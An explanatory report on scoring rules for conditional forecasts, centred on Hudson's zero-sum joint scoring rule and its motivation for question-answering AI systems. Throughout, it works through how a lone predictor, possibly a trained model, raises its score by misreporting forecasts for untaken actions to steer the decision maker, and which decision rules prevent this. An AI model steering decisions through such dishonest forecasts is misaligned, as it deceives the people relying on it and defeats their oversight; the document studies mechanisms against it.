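# Scoring two predictors against each other: the zero-sum result for honest conditional forecasts

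## Conditional forecasts and why a single forecaster misreports them

A conditional forecast gives the probabilities of the possible outcomes if someone takes a particular action. A hospital might want the chance that a patient dies with extra care and the chance without it. In an example from *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011), a television network might want the chance that each of two new shows draws ten million viewers. A predictor, which may be a consultant or a machine-learning model, supplies the forecasts, and the decision maker reads them and picks an action. The predictor receives a payment, or a training signal if it is a model, that depends on how accurate the forecasts turn out to be.

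Only one show can air in a given slot, so nobody learns whether the forecast for the other show was accurate. A predictor who cares only about its accuracy payment can therefore gain by lying about one action so that the decision maker takes a different one. In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that a large and natural class of payments cannot remove this problem with a single predictor. Rubi Hudson showed in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2025) that adding a second predictor can remove it. If both predictors know the same things and each earns its own accuracy score minus the other's, the decision maker takes the best action in equilibrium. Hudson is interested in AI systems restricted to answering questions, but the theory applies to anyone who sells forecasts to someone who will act on them.

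### Strictly proper scores

Rewarding a predictor for accuracy requires a score, a number computed from the forecast and the outcome. Suppose a predictor's score is the probability it gave to the actual outcome, and it thinks rain has a 0.6 chance. An honest report scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, but claiming that rain is certain scores 0.6 on average. This is the linear score, which Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give as an example of a rule that has intuitive appeal but rewards exaggeration.

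A score is strictly proper if, whatever the predictor believes, reporting that belief gives it a strictly higher expected score than any other report. If another report can tie with the honest one but none can beat it, the score is merely proper. The idea came out of weather forecasting. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) credit Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, at a score that forecasters could not exploit by misreporting their beliefs, and John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the general condition, in 1956. Much of the recent literature treats scores as penalties to be minimised, but in this report a higher score is always better.

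What follows uses two strictly proper scores. In both, p is the probability of success that the predictor reports, and q is the true probability, which we assume for now that the predictor knows.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the outcome that occurred, so it equals ln p after a success and ln(1 − p) after a failure. Its expected value is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). The slope of the expected value in p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is positive below p = q, zero at p = q and negative above it, so the honest report is the only one that maximizes the expected score.

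The Brier score, or quadratic score, subtracts a squared error for each possible outcome. With two outcomes the errors are equal, so the score is −2(1 − p)² after a success and −2p² after a failure. Waghmare and Ziegel write the binary version without the 2, which changes only the units. Among public forecasting tournaments, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

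The loss from misreporting is the expected score of the honest report minus the expected score of the report that the predictor actually gave. Gneiting and Raftery call it the divergence. Under a strictly proper score it is zero for the honest report and positive for every other. For the Brier score with two outcomes, multiplying out the expected value gives

−2[q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²] = −2q(1 − q) − 2(p − q)².

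The first term on the right is the expected score for an honest report, so the expected loss from misreporting is 2(p − q)². For the logarithmic score, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). A predictor who believes 0.5 and reports 0.2 loses 0.18 under the Brier score and 0.223 under the logarithmic score. A predictor who gives probability zero to something that can happen has an infinite expected loss under the logarithmic score, whereas the Brier loss with two outcomes never exceeds 2.

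The whole difficulty with conditional forecasts arises because an honest predictor's expected score depends on the true chance of the event. If that chance is q, the honest expected Brier score is −2q(1 − q), which rises from −0.5 at q = 0.5 to −0.18 at q = 0.9. The honest expected logarithmic score rises from −0.693 to −0.325 over the same range. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, setting aside some irregular cases, a score is strictly proper exactly when the honest expected score is a strictly convex function of the true distribution, meaning that its curve bends upwards everywhere. If the score also treats success and failure alike, the curve is symmetric around 0.5 and lowest there, so honest predictors expect higher scores on predictable events than on coin flips. A weather forecaster cannot exploit this, because the weather does not depend on the forecast.

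### Forecasts that affect their own outcomes

Many forecasts affect the outcomes they predict. Forecasts of inflation change how consumers spend, and forecasts of crime change where the police patrol. Computer scientists call this performative prediction. A forecast can make its predicted outcome more likely or less likely, and the paper *prediction performativity and potential outcomes* gives an example of each. A forecast that someone is at high risk of unemployment can help cause the unemployment, while a forecast that a pneumonia patient is at low risk can mislead the staff who decide on treatment and so make the forecast wrong.

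Hudson's example is an intensive care unit that gives extra care to every patient whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% under ordinary care and 20% with extra care. Any forecast above 70% triggers extra care, which lowers the risk to 20%, while any other forecast leaves the risk at 90%, so no single number is correct. When the hospital trains the predictor by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model to reduce its recent errors, the forecasts keep moving above and below 70%, a finding Hudson takes from a 2021 paper by Bell and colleagues.

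A predictor that optimises its score outright does settle, on exactly 70%. That is the closest report to the true 90% risk that doesn't trigger extra care, and it scores −0.26 under the Brier score. Any higher report triggers the extra care, which lowers the true risk to 20%, and scores below −0.82. The highest-scoring forecast is wrong by twenty percentage points and leaves the patient with the higher of the two risks of death.

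The forecast affects the patient's outcome only through what the staff do in response, so the hospital can ask for two forecasts instead of one, the risk with extra care and the risk without it. These have definite right answers, 20% and 90%, whatever the predictor reports. Conditioning on the response removes the forecast's effect on the outcome, at least when the actions are specific enough that the forecast can't affect it in any other way.

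The predictor can still influence the outcome, though, because the pair of forecasts now determines which action the hospital takes. If the predictor is honest, the patient gets extra care, and the expected Brier score is −0.32. If it instead reports a 90% risk without extra care and, say, 95% with it, extra care looks harmful, so the hospital withholds it. The 90% forecast is then accurate, and the predictor's expected score is −0.18. Hudson argues that a lone predictor does best by reporting this dishonest pair.

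### An example with two actions

A simpler case, which Hudson takes from Othman and Sandholm, isolates the incentive. A decision maker chooses between action A, which succeeds with probability 0.5, and action B, which succeeds with probability 0.25. The decision maker takes the action with the higher reported chance of success. The predictor knows both true probabilities and earns the logarithmic score on its forecast for the action taken.

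If it reports honestly, the decision maker takes A, and the expected score is 0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.693.

If the forecaster reports 0.2 for A and reports honestly on B, the decision maker takes B, and the forecaster's expected score is 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562.

The lie raises the predictor's score by 0.131 and halves the decision maker's chance of success. Steering here means misreporting to change which action the decision maker takes, and not every form of it raises the predictor's score. The table also shows two other lies and includes the Brier score for comparison.

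| Report for A | Report for B | Action taken | Expected log score | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | 0.25 (honest) | A | −0.693 | −0.500 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 (honest) | A | −0.714 | −0.520 |
| 0.5 (honest) | 0.6 | B | −0.815 | −0.620 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 (honest) | B | −0.562 | −0.375 |

If the predictor lowers its forecast for A but the decision maker still takes A, the predictor only loses accuracy. Inflating the forecast for B enough to move the choice to B also loses accuracy, because the inflated forecast is then the one scored. Lowering the forecast for A far enough to move the choice to B carries no penalty, because the forecast for A is then not scored. How far below that point the forecast falls doesn't matter, so the predictor could report 0.1 or 0.01 for A and still score −0.562.

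The gain comes from B being the more predictable action, with a chance of success further from 0.5. Under either score, with two actions and two outcomes, steering raises the predictor's expected score exactly when the true chances of success add up to less than one (provided the worse action has some chance of success, so that the predictor can report a lower chance for the better one). Here they add up to 0.75. In the hospital example, the chances of survival are 0.8 and 0.1, which also add up to less than one. If extra care had cut the risk of death to 5%, the sum would have been 1.05 and the single predictor would have had no reason to lie. So a single predictor is sometimes honest, but the decision maker cannot tell when from the reports, because that requires knowing the true probabilities, which the predictor was hired to supply.

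Experience doesn't expose the false forecast for A either. If the same choice comes up a thousand times, the decision maker takes B every time, B succeeds in about a quarter of the cases, and the predictor's forecast of 0.25 for B proves accurate. The forecast for A is never tested. A decision maker who compared this predictor with an honest one on average score would even prefer the dishonest one, which scores −0.562 against −0.693. Gneiting and Raftery warn that in ordinary forecasting, scores from different sets of situations mix the forecaster's skill with how predictable the situations were. In weather forecasting, predictability differs by season and location, whereas here the predictor created the difference by steering the decision maker to B.

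### The impossibility theorem

Othman and Sandholm's theorem, in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, rules out many of the scores one might try as a fix. As Hudson restates it, no symmetric score for a single predictor is quasi-strictly proper when the decision maker uses the max decision rule.

Under the max decision rule, you take the action whose reported outcomes you like best. If the only outcomes are success and failure, that is the action with the highest reported chance of success.

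A score is symmetric if relabelling the outcomes or the actions in both the forecast and the record of what happened leaves the payment unchanged. The logarithmic and Brier scores are both symmetric, so a predictor who gave 0.8 to the outcome that occurred earns the same whether that outcome was a success or a failure. Hudson wants symmetry because a symmetric payment can be set without stating how much the decision maker values each outcome. In AI alignment, the difficulty of writing such a statement is a large part of the problem. Without symmetry, a payment with a suitable bonus for success can make honesty optimal for a single predictor.

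Quasi-strictly proper takes more care. Strict properness would require the predictor to do strictly worse after any misreport, including one about an action that the decision maker does not take. With a single predictor and a decision maker who never randomises, that is too much to ask, and Othman and Sandholm showed that no score achieves it. The weaker requirement, in the form that Chen and Kash gave it, has two parts:

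- the honest report earns at least as much in expectation as any other report;
- it earns strictly more than any report that misstates the forecast for an action which the decision maker, on reading that report, might take.

The decision maker can accept that the predictor may have no positive reason to tell the truth about untaken actions, provided that it gains nothing by lying about them. In the example with A and B, the lie of 0.2 violates the first part, because the predictor earns less by being honest, so the logarithmic score is not even proper under the max rule. The lie does not violate the second part, because the forecast for B, the action taken, is true.

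With two outcomes and a score that depends only on the forecast for the action taken, changing the formula does not help. Suppose such a score were quasi-strictly proper. If action A has no chance of success and the predictor reports zero for it, the decision maker takes B as long as B's reported chance is above zero. The predictor then faces an ordinary one-action problem, where the second requirement makes the score strictly proper, so its honest expected value is strictly convex in the true chance. By symmetry, this curve is the same for both actions and has its lowest point at 0.5, so it falls steadily between 0 and 0.5. Now take any two actions with different chances of success, both above 0 and no higher than 0.5. The worse action pays an honest predictor more, and the predictor can get the decision maker to take it by understating the better one. The score ignores the forecast for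 the action not taken, so this lie goes unpenalized and the first requirement fails. Multiplying the payment by ten also multiplies the gain from lying by ten.

The original wording of this definition, in Othman and Sandholm's 2010 paper, was different, and Chen and Kash found that it fails when actions tie. Suppose both actions succeed with probability 0.5 and the predictor reports 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B. The error in A's forecast does no harm, because the decision maker takes B, which is as good as A, and the forecast for B is right. Yet because of reports like this one, even the score that Othman and Sandholm built for the max rule fails their own definition. The second requirement above fixes this by using the action that follows from the report actually given. Hudson instead avoids the problem by assuming that the decision maker has some way of breaking ties and so always has a single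 best action.

With several predictors, the definition must also account for what the others report. Hudson calls a payment and decision rule jointly quasi-strictly proper if it meets three conditions. First, honesty by everyone is an equilibrium, meaning that no predictor can gain by changing its own report alone. Second, the decision maker takes the best action in every equilibrium. Third, whichever action the decision maker takes, each predictor does strictly best by being honest about that action and gains nothing by lying about other actions. In the earlier version of *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) directly required that in every equilibrium all predictors report their true beliefs about the best action. Under either wording, forecasts for untaken actions can be wrong.

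## Paying each predictor the difference between two scores

Hudson has the decision maker collect a forecast for every action from each of two predictors, take one action and wait for the outcome. The decision maker then scores both forecasts for that action with the same strictly proper score and pays each predictor its own score minus the rival's. If s is the score, a is the action taken, and p1(a) and p2(a) are the two forecasts for it, the payments are

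S1 = s(p1(a)) − s(p2(a))

S2 = s(p2(a)) − s(p1(a)) = −S1.

Whatever one predictor gains, the other loses. Forecasts for untaken actions still go unscored.

With n predictors, each earns its own score minus the average score of the other n − 1, and the payments still add up to zero. Metaculus already uses this formula to score forecasters on ordinary questions. Its *Scores FAQ* defines the Peer score as 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's.

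### Why a more predictable action no longer pays

Write G(a) for the honest expected score on action a, and L1(a) and L2(a) for the two predictors' losses from misreporting on it. The first predictor's expected payment is then

[G(a) − L1(a)] − [G(a) − L2(a)] = L2(a) − L1(a).

The lone predictor lied about action A because G(a) is higher for B, by 0.131 under the logarithmic score. With two predictors, moving the decision maker from A to B raises both scores by that amount, so subtracting one score from the other cancels it and leaves only the rival's error minus the predictor's own. Under the Brier score with two outcomes, that difference is 2(p2 − q)² − 2(p1 − q)², where q is the true chance of success for the action taken.

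Each predictor is still rewarded for accuracy, because it cannot change its rival's report. As long as the action stays the same, L2(a) is constant for the first predictor, so the first predictor maximizes its payment by making L1(a) zero, which only the honest forecast does.

A predictor who tells the lie that worked before can now at best break even. The true chances of success are 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B. The liar reports 0.2 for A and is honest about B, while its rival is honest about both. If the decision maker still takes A, the liar's payment is ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.916 after a success and ln 0.8 − ln 0.5 = 0.470 after a failure. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the liar loses 0.223 on average. If the lie gets the decision maker to take B instead, the payment is zero because both predictors gave the same forecast for B.

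A machine-learning model can learn from the score difference even when both predictors make identical forecasts and the difference is always zero. Training depends on how the difference would change if the model's forecast changed, and that is the same as under the ordinary score. In one of Hudson's experiments, a model trains against a copy of itself that makes identical predictions, and the training procedure treats the copy's forecasts as constants. The model's forecasts become more accurate even though the difference stays at zero.

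With more than two predictors, each one's expected payment is the average of the others' losses minus its own. Suppose three predictors report 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 for A, and the decision maker takes A. Their Brier losses are 0, 0.02 and 0.18, so their expected payments are 0.10, 0.07 and −0.17. The predictor that reported 0.4 expects to profit despite being inaccurate, because one of its rivals was much less accurate. Reporting 0.5 would have raised its expected payment to 0.09.

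### An honest predictor never expects to lose

Suppose the first predictor reports honestly on every action. Then L1(a) is zero for every a, so the predictor's expected payment is L2(a) if the decision maker takes action a. This loss is never negative, so an honest predictor's expected payment is at least zero, whatever the rival reports and however the decision maker chooses. If the decision maker randomises, the expected payment is an average of the L2(a) values, so it is still at least zero.

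The guarantee holds only in expectation, so an honest predictor can lose on a particular outcome. In the example above, the honest rival loses 0.470 each time A fails. The guarantee also requires honesty about every action, since a predictor who was truthful only about A could lose in expectation if the decision maker took B.

Hudson's first lemma is that both predictors expect a payment of exactly zero in every equilibrium. Each could switch to full honesty and expect at least zero, so each must already expect at least zero. The two payments always add up to zero, so neither predictor can expect more than zero unless the other expects less. The same argument works for n predictors. It requires shared knowledge, because predictors with different beliefs could both expect to profit from the same bet.

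The identity also shows that it is an equilibrium for both predictors to be honest. If the rival is honest about every action, L2(a) is always zero, so the first predictor's expected payment is −L1(a). This is never positive, and honesty earns zero, so no lie can do better. The argument holds for any decision rule, even one that picks the action that looks worst or ignores the forecasts and always picks B.

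So the payment alone cannot ensure a good decision. There may also be other equilibria. If both predictors report 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B, the decision maker takes B and both earn zero, as they would if they told the truth, so the decision maker can't detect the lie from the payments. Either predictor would expect to earn 0.223 if it told the truth about A and the decision maker then took A. Whether telling the truth would lead the decision maker to take A depends on what the decision maker does when the two forecasts disagree.

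### When honesty is not the best reply

Honesty guarantees a predictor at least zero, but it is not a dominant strategy, meaning one that does at least as well as any alternative whatever the other side does. If the rival is right about A but badly wrong about B, an honest predictor earns nothing when the decision maker takes A, but would earn the rival's whole loss on B if the decision maker took B. The predictor may then earn more by lying about one of the actions to get the decision maker to take B.

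This is consistent with the equilibrium result, which assumes an honest rival, but that result is weaker than what the same subtraction achieves in ordinary forecasting. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, study groups who bet on events such as a horse race or an election. Each participant gets the highest expected payout by reporting honestly, whatever the others report. The reports cannot change which race is run, so the rival's loss is a constant that a participant's own report doesn't affect. When forecasts guide a decision, the rival's loss is constant only for a given action, so a predictor who can choose the action can choose which of the rival's errors to profit from.

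### Prizes for winning and infinite scores

The payment has to be the difference itself. Suppose the decision maker instead gives a prize to whichever predictor scores higher. Both predictors know that an action succeeds with probability 0.25, and one of them reports 0.25. If the other reports 0.24, it wins the prize whenever the action fails, which is 75% of the time. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* examines such exaggeration among competitive forecasters and notes that it can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident.

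Milder changes to the difference can have a similar effect. In tournaments, Metaculus divides the prize money in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total Peer score and pays nothing to those with negative totals. Metaculus acknowledges that forecasters with totals near zero could win a little money by making their forecasts more extreme, but considers the effect small enough to ignore.

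The logarithmic score is minus infinity for a predictor who gave probability zero to what happened. If only one predictor did this, the payments are defined but infinite, so nobody could pay them. If both did, the difference between their scores is undefined, because it subtracts minus infinity from minus infinity. An honest predictor never gives probability zero to something that can happen, but a payment rule has to cover dishonest reports too. Metaculus keeps every score finite by limiting forecasts on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%, but then someone who believes 0.01% can't report that. The Brier score is always finite, so it needs no such limit.

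### Where the formula came from

Economists and decision theorists were subtracting one forecaster's score from another's long before Hudson, for other reasons. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, wanted a single forecast that combined what many people knew. He introduced the market scoring rule, which lets anyone replace the current forecast. Whoever replaces it earns the new forecast's score minus the old one's. Replacing the old forecast doesn't change its score, so people do best by forecasting honestly.

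Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, came closer to Hudson's formula. Their forecasters predict the same event, and each is paid their own score minus the average score of the others. Kilgour and Gerchak had in mind bets among several people and surveys with a fixed budget. *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule* describes the scheme as proper and self-financing, since the forecasters share a pool of rewards that the organiser can set at zero.

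Lambert and colleagues extended the scheme to people who stake different amounts. Each participant gets back its stake, plus the stake multiplied by its own score minus the stake-weighted average score. That average includes the participant's own score, so with two equal stakes the net payment per unit staked is half of Hudson's difference. They also proved the zero guarantee in this setting. Nobody need expect a loss, because an honest participant's expected score is at least as high as anyone else's, and therefore at least as high as the average.

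All of this was published before Othman and Sandholm proved their impossibility theorem in 2010. But Kilgour, Gerchak and Lambert's group used the subtraction to reward accuracy without outside money. In their settings the forecasts did not influence which event happened, so there was no steering to remove. Hudson's 2025 paper cites Hanson's article but not Kilgour and Gerchak's, so Hudson may well have reached the formula independently.

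In 2023, Hudson and Johannes Treutlein published the first version of the result on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Hudson then asked for four months' salary on Manifund, a site where researchers raise money for projects, to turn the result into a paper. In progress reports there, he wrote that he had proved that only zero-sum payments give the desired incentives, extended the result to decisions based on the average of the forecasts, and run the experiments. He also worked out a version for decision markets, where traders bet on what will follow from each action, but cut it from the paper for space. The only result he hoped for but did not get was an extension to predictors with private information.

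### How a subsidy brings steering back

In every equilibrium of Hudson's scheme, each predictor expects to earn nothing, so a consultant has little financial reason to take part. Hanson identified a similar problem in ordinary betting markets, where rational people who have already hedged their risks should not want to bet against each other, since some can gain only what others lose. His market scoring rule solves it with a subsidy. A patron supplies the starting forecast and pays the first person who replaces it the new forecast's score minus the starting forecast's score. When we add up everyone's payments, the intermediate scores cancel, and the patron pays the score of the last forecast minus the score of the first.

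Hanson also hoped that such markets would guide decisions, for example by forecasting a company's stock price if it fires its chief executive. The subsidy is a problem for forecasts of this kind. A predictor paid against a fixed starting forecast expects to earn the starting forecast's loss on the action taken, minus its own loss. If it is honest about that action, its own loss is zero, so it prefers whichever action the starting forecast got most wrong.

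The table shows the size of this incentive under the logarithmic score for the same two actions, with true chances of 0.5 and 0.25. The last two columns show what a predictor expects if it is honest about the action the decision maker takes.

| Starting forecast for A | Starting forecast for B | Expected payment if A is taken | Expected payment if B is taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.131 |
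| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.144 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.253 |

With a starting forecast of 0.5 for both actions, the gain from steering to B is 0.131, the same as the lone predictor's original gain. A forecast of 0.5 scores ln 0.5 whatever happens, so subtracting its score doesn't change the difference between the actions. In the second row, the predictor prefers A, which happens to suit the decision maker. In the third, the starting forecast is too optimistic about B, and the gain from steering to B nearly doubles. To choose a starting forecast that made the predictor indifferent, the decision maker would have to know how wrong that forecast was about each action, which again requires the true probabilities.

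Hiring a second predictor does not help if the decision maker pays both predictors against the starting forecast instead of against each other. Suppose the starting forecast is 0.5 for both actions, and both predictors report 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B. The decision maker takes B, and each predictor expects a payment of 0.131. If one predictor told the truth about A and this led the decision maker to take A, that predictor's expected payment would fall to zero. If each predictor were instead paid the difference between the two scores, the same correction would raise its expected payment from zero to 0.223.

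Hanson's sequence of replacements lies somewhere in between. A later trader can profit by correcting a false forecast for A, which discourages earlier traders from making one. But no one can correct the last trader. If the last trader finds the forecast for B wrong and the forecast for A right, it gains by correcting the forecast for B and lowering the forecast for A enough that the decision maker chooses B.

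A flat fee avoids the problem. If each predictor receives the score difference plus a sum that is the same whichever action the decision maker takes, the sum gives it no reason to prefer one action to another. Hudson allowed for such a constant in the December 2024 version of the paper. The 2025 version replaces it with a more general term that may depend on the other predictors' reports, which a predictor can't change. In both versions he sets the term to zero to keep the proofs simple. With a fixed fee, each predictor's expected total payment in equilibrium equals the fee.

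## How the decision maker chooses when the predictors disagree

The score difference makes honesty an equilibrium under any decision rule, meaning any procedure that turns two sets of forecasts into one choice. The rule, especially how it chooses when the forecasts conflict, determines whether there are also equilibria in which the decision maker takes a worse action.

In the earlier example, actions A and B have true chances of success of 0.5 and 0.25. Both predictors falsely report 0.2 for A and are honest about B, so the decision maker takes B. The table shows the score one predictor would expect if it alone corrected its forecast for A to 0.5, under five decision rules and using the logarithmic score.

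| Decision rule | What the decision maker does with reports of 0.5 and 0.2 for A | Action taken | Expected payment for the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Uses the better report, 0.5 | A | 0.223 |
| Pessimistic | Uses the worse report, 0.2 | B | 0 |
| Averaging | Uses the average, 0.35 | A | 0.223 |
| Believing one predictor at random | Uses 0.5 or 0.2 with equal chance | A half the time | 0.112 |
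| Disagreement-seeking | Takes A because the reports for it differ | A | 0.223 |

Wherever the correction pays, the shared lie is not an equilibrium.

### The optimistic rule

Under the optimistic rule, the decision maker judges each action by the more favourable of the two reports and takes the action that looks best. In the December 2024 version of the paper, Hudson called this rule "optimistic-max". The 2025 version calls it "ISA-max", short for "independent from suboptimal alternatives". With more than two possible outcomes, the more favourable report is the one whose distribution the decision maker prefers, so the decision maker has to be able to rank distributions but doesn't have to assign them numerical values.

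The table shows how the rule deals with predictors who understate the best action, but the rule also deals with predictors who overstate a worse one. Suppose both are honest about A but report 0.6 for B instead of the true 0.25, so the decision maker takes B. If one of them corrects its forecast, the decision maker still takes B, because it judges B by the other's 0.6. The corrected forecast now beats the false one by 0.253 on average, so this shared lie isn't an equilibrium either. If only one predictor overstated B, it would lose by the same 0.253 on average and would do better to be honest.

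Under this rule, one predictor can make an action look good, but it can't make an action look bad if another predictor reports favourably on it. Hudson proves that when this rule is combined with the score difference, the decision maker takes the best action in every equilibrium. The result holds for two or more predictors, because one favourable report is enough however many others contradict it.

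Statisticians use a similar method in bandit problems, where a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Some algorithms treat each machine as if it were about as good as the evidence so far allows, so the gambler tries the uncertain ones and learns how well they pay. The gambler has to pay for those trials, but when two predictors know the truth, the prospect of a trial is enough to deter them from lying.

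### Why caution backfires

A cautious decision maker might judge each action by the worse of the two reports, which lets either predictor veto an action. Suppose the first predictor reports that A is certain to fail, the second is honest about everything, and both report 0.25 for B. The decision maker rates A at 0 and B at 0.25, and takes B. Both forecasts for B are correct, so both predictors score zero.

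The first predictor can't improve on this, because nobody expects to gain against a fully honest rival. The second would gain 0.5 under the Brier score if the decision maker took A, because the first predictor's forecast for A is wrong. But nothing the second reports can raise A above the first predictor's zero. The most it can do is report zero for B as well, which makes the two actions tie. If ties go to B, the decision maker still takes B, and the second predictor has only made its own forecast wrong. These reports are therefore an equilibrium, and the decision maker takes the worse action even though one predictor is fully honest.

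Breaking ties in favour of A would let the second predictor overcome the veto in this way, but it would protect only A, and the decision maker has to choose a tie-breaking rule before knowing which action is better. Limiting forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, as Metaculus does, doesn't help either, because a predictor can still veto an action by reporting 0.1%.

The same failure appears in the theory of logical inductors. A logical inductor is an idealised market in which traders bet on mathematical statements and the prices serve as probabilities. Suppose a program can take either 5 dollars or 10, and decides by looking up the market's forecast for each choice. The bets are conditional, so the market cancels any bet about a choice the program doesn't make. One trader holds most of the money and bets that taking the 10 would yield nothing, while betting accurately on the 5. The program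 therefore takes the 5. The market then cancels the trader's false bets, its accurate bets lose no money, and it can repeat this the next day. Other traders may know the cancelled bets were false, but they don't have enough money to move the price.

The rich trader is in the same position as the predictor who vetoes A. If the program chose by the most favourable bet on each choice instead of the market price, one small trader could get it to take the 10, and the rich trader would lose money.

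### Averaging the reports

Many people faced with two conflicting forecasts would average them. Hudson calls this the mean-max rule: the decision maker averages the reported probabilities for each action and takes the action with the best average. His theorem for this rule needs a condition on the decision maker's preferences, the Independence axiom. For any distributions a, b and c over outcomes, and any weight p greater than 0 and at most 1, the decision maker prefers a to b exactly when it prefers

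pa + (1 − p)c to pb + (1 − p)c.

Under the independence axiom, mixing the same third distribution into both options never changes which one the decision maker prefers. Anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies the axiom. So does someone with lexicographic preferences, who might rank treatments by survival and look at cost only to break ties. Someone who places extra value on certainty may violate it, because a sure outcome stops being sure once anything else is mixed in.

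The axiom applies here because the average of two reports is an equal mixture of them. If one predictor replaces its forecast for A with a more favourable one, the average for A therefore becomes more favourable too, whatever the other predictor reported.

Hudson proves that with two predictors and a decision maker who satisfies the axiom, averaging meets the same standard as the optimistic rule, even though one predictor can greatly lower the average for A by reporting zero. Suppose A succeeds with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.55. If the first predictor reports 0 for A and 0.55 for B, and the second reports honestly, the averages are 0.3 for A and 0.55 for B, so the decision maker takes B.

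The second predictor can do better by reporting the true 0.6 for A and a false 0 for B. The averages are then 0.3 for A and 0.275 for B, so the decision maker takes A. The false forecast for B doesn't hurt the second predictor's score because it is never scored, while the first predictor's error on A gives the second a 0.72 advantage under the Brier score. A predictor who foresees this reply won't report zero for A.

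The reply works against any rival who is honest about B. The second predictor's report of zero for B cuts B's average to half of B's true chance, while its honest report for A keeps A's average at half of A's true chance or more. A rival could block the reply by also exaggerating B, for example by reporting 0 for A and 0.9 for B. The second predictor then does better to give up on A and report 0 for A and 0.55 for B. The decision maker takes B, and the second predictor gains 0.245 from the rival's exaggeration. The second predictor can therefore gain however the rival tries to keep the decision maker from A.

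### Three predictors can get stuck

With three predictors, averaging can fail. Suppose the true chances are still 0.6 for A and 0.55 for B, and all three predictors report 0 for A and 0.55 for B. The decision maker takes B, and each predictor scores zero. Even if one predictor favors A as much as it can, by reporting 1 for A and 0 for B, the averages are 0.333 for A and 0.367 for B, so the decision maker still takes B. No predictor can change the action alone, and all three forecasts for B are already correct, so none can gain by changing its report. The decision maker loses only 0.05 here, but the reports would still be an equilibrium if A's true chance were 0.95.

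When all the predictors underrate the better option, one of them can sometimes gain by exaggerating its chance. Suppose the true chances are 0.45 for A and 0.4 for B, and all three predictors report 0 for A and 0.4 for B. If one of them instead reports 0.85 for A and 0 for B, the averages become 0.283 and 0.267, and the decision maker takes A. The exaggeration lowers that predictor's Brier score by 0.32, but the others' error lowers theirs by 0.405, so it still gains. If B's chance is above 0.5, no exaggeration is large enough to make the decision maker take A. Changing the decision is harder in larger groups, because one report among ten can move an average by at most a tenth.

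Two of the three predictors could escape by changing their reports together. Suppose the true chances are again 0.6 for A and 0.55 for B. If two predictors report 0.6 for A and 0 for B, the averages are 0.4 and 0.183. The decision maker takes A, the two expect 0.36 each, and the third expects to lose 0.72. Hudson uses this idea to extend the theorem to any number of predictors, but only for strong equilibria, in which no group of predictors can change its reports together so that some of its members gain and none lose. Hiring two predictors is simpler, because the extension helps only if the predictors can coordinate, and a decision maker who hires competing consultants may not want them to.

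### Believing one predictor at random

The decision maker can also pick a predictor at random after they have all reported, and take the action that ranks highest under that predictor's forecasts. Hudson calls this the random-max rule and proves that it works for any number of predictors, without the Independence axiom. In equilibrium, the best action ranks highest under every predictor's forecasts, so the decision maker takes it whichever predictor is picked.

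The draw matters because always believing the same predictor would fail. The true chances are again 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B. Suppose the first predictor reports 0.2 for A and is honest about B. If the decision maker always believes the first predictor, it takes B, and an honest second predictor scores zero and can't prevent this. If the decision maker draws lots instead, it believes the second predictor half the time and takes A. The first predictor then loses 0.223 whenever A is taken, or 0.112 on average, and would do better to be honest.

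The general argument for two predictors considers what happens if one of them switches to reporting honestly on every action. The decision maker then takes the best action if it believes the honest predictor, and the rival's favourite if it believes the rival. Either way, the honest predictor expects to earn the rival's loss on the action taken. In equilibrium neither predictor can expect to earn more than zero, so the rival's forecasts must be correct for both the best action and its own favourite. Since the rival is correct about both and ranks its favourite first, its favourite must be the best action. The same reasoning applies with the roles reversed. Each predictor needs some chance of being believed, but the chances don't have to be equal.

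In the December 2024 version of the paper, Hudson also tried to make averaging work with three or more predictors by adding randomness. The decision maker averages all the reports most of the time and occasionally leaves one predictor out at random. Hudson states a theorem that this works for any number of predictors. The 2025 version omits the theorem, which appears to be wrong for three predictors when the decision maker rarely leaves one out.

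For example, suppose the three predictors report 0 for A and 0.55 for B, the true chances are 0.6 and 0.55, and the decision maker leaves one predictor out 3% of the time. A predictor who wants A taken can succeed only if it reports less than 0.45 for B and the decision maker leaves out one of the other two, which happens 2% of the time. In the other 98% of cases, the decision maker takes B and the predictor loses more than 0.02 under the Brier score for its false forecast, or more than 0.0196 on average. In the 2% of cases when the decision maker takes A, the predictor gains at most 0.72, or 0.0144 on average. The expected loss is larger than the expected gain, so the three predictors stay stuck on B.

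The decision maker can fix this by occasionally believing one predictor alone, instead of leaving one out, and averaging the predictions the rest of the time. The argument for the random-max rule then also applies here, so in equilibrium every predictor is correct about the best action and ranks it first. Under the Independence axiom, an action that every predictor ranks first also has the best average.

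### Seeking out disagreement

Under all of these rules, predictors can make some false forecasts for untaken actions without being penalized. Suppose both report 0.5 for A, which is its true chance, and 0.1 for B, whose true chance is 0.25. Under the optimistic rule the decision maker takes A, and neither predictor gains by correcting its forecast for B.

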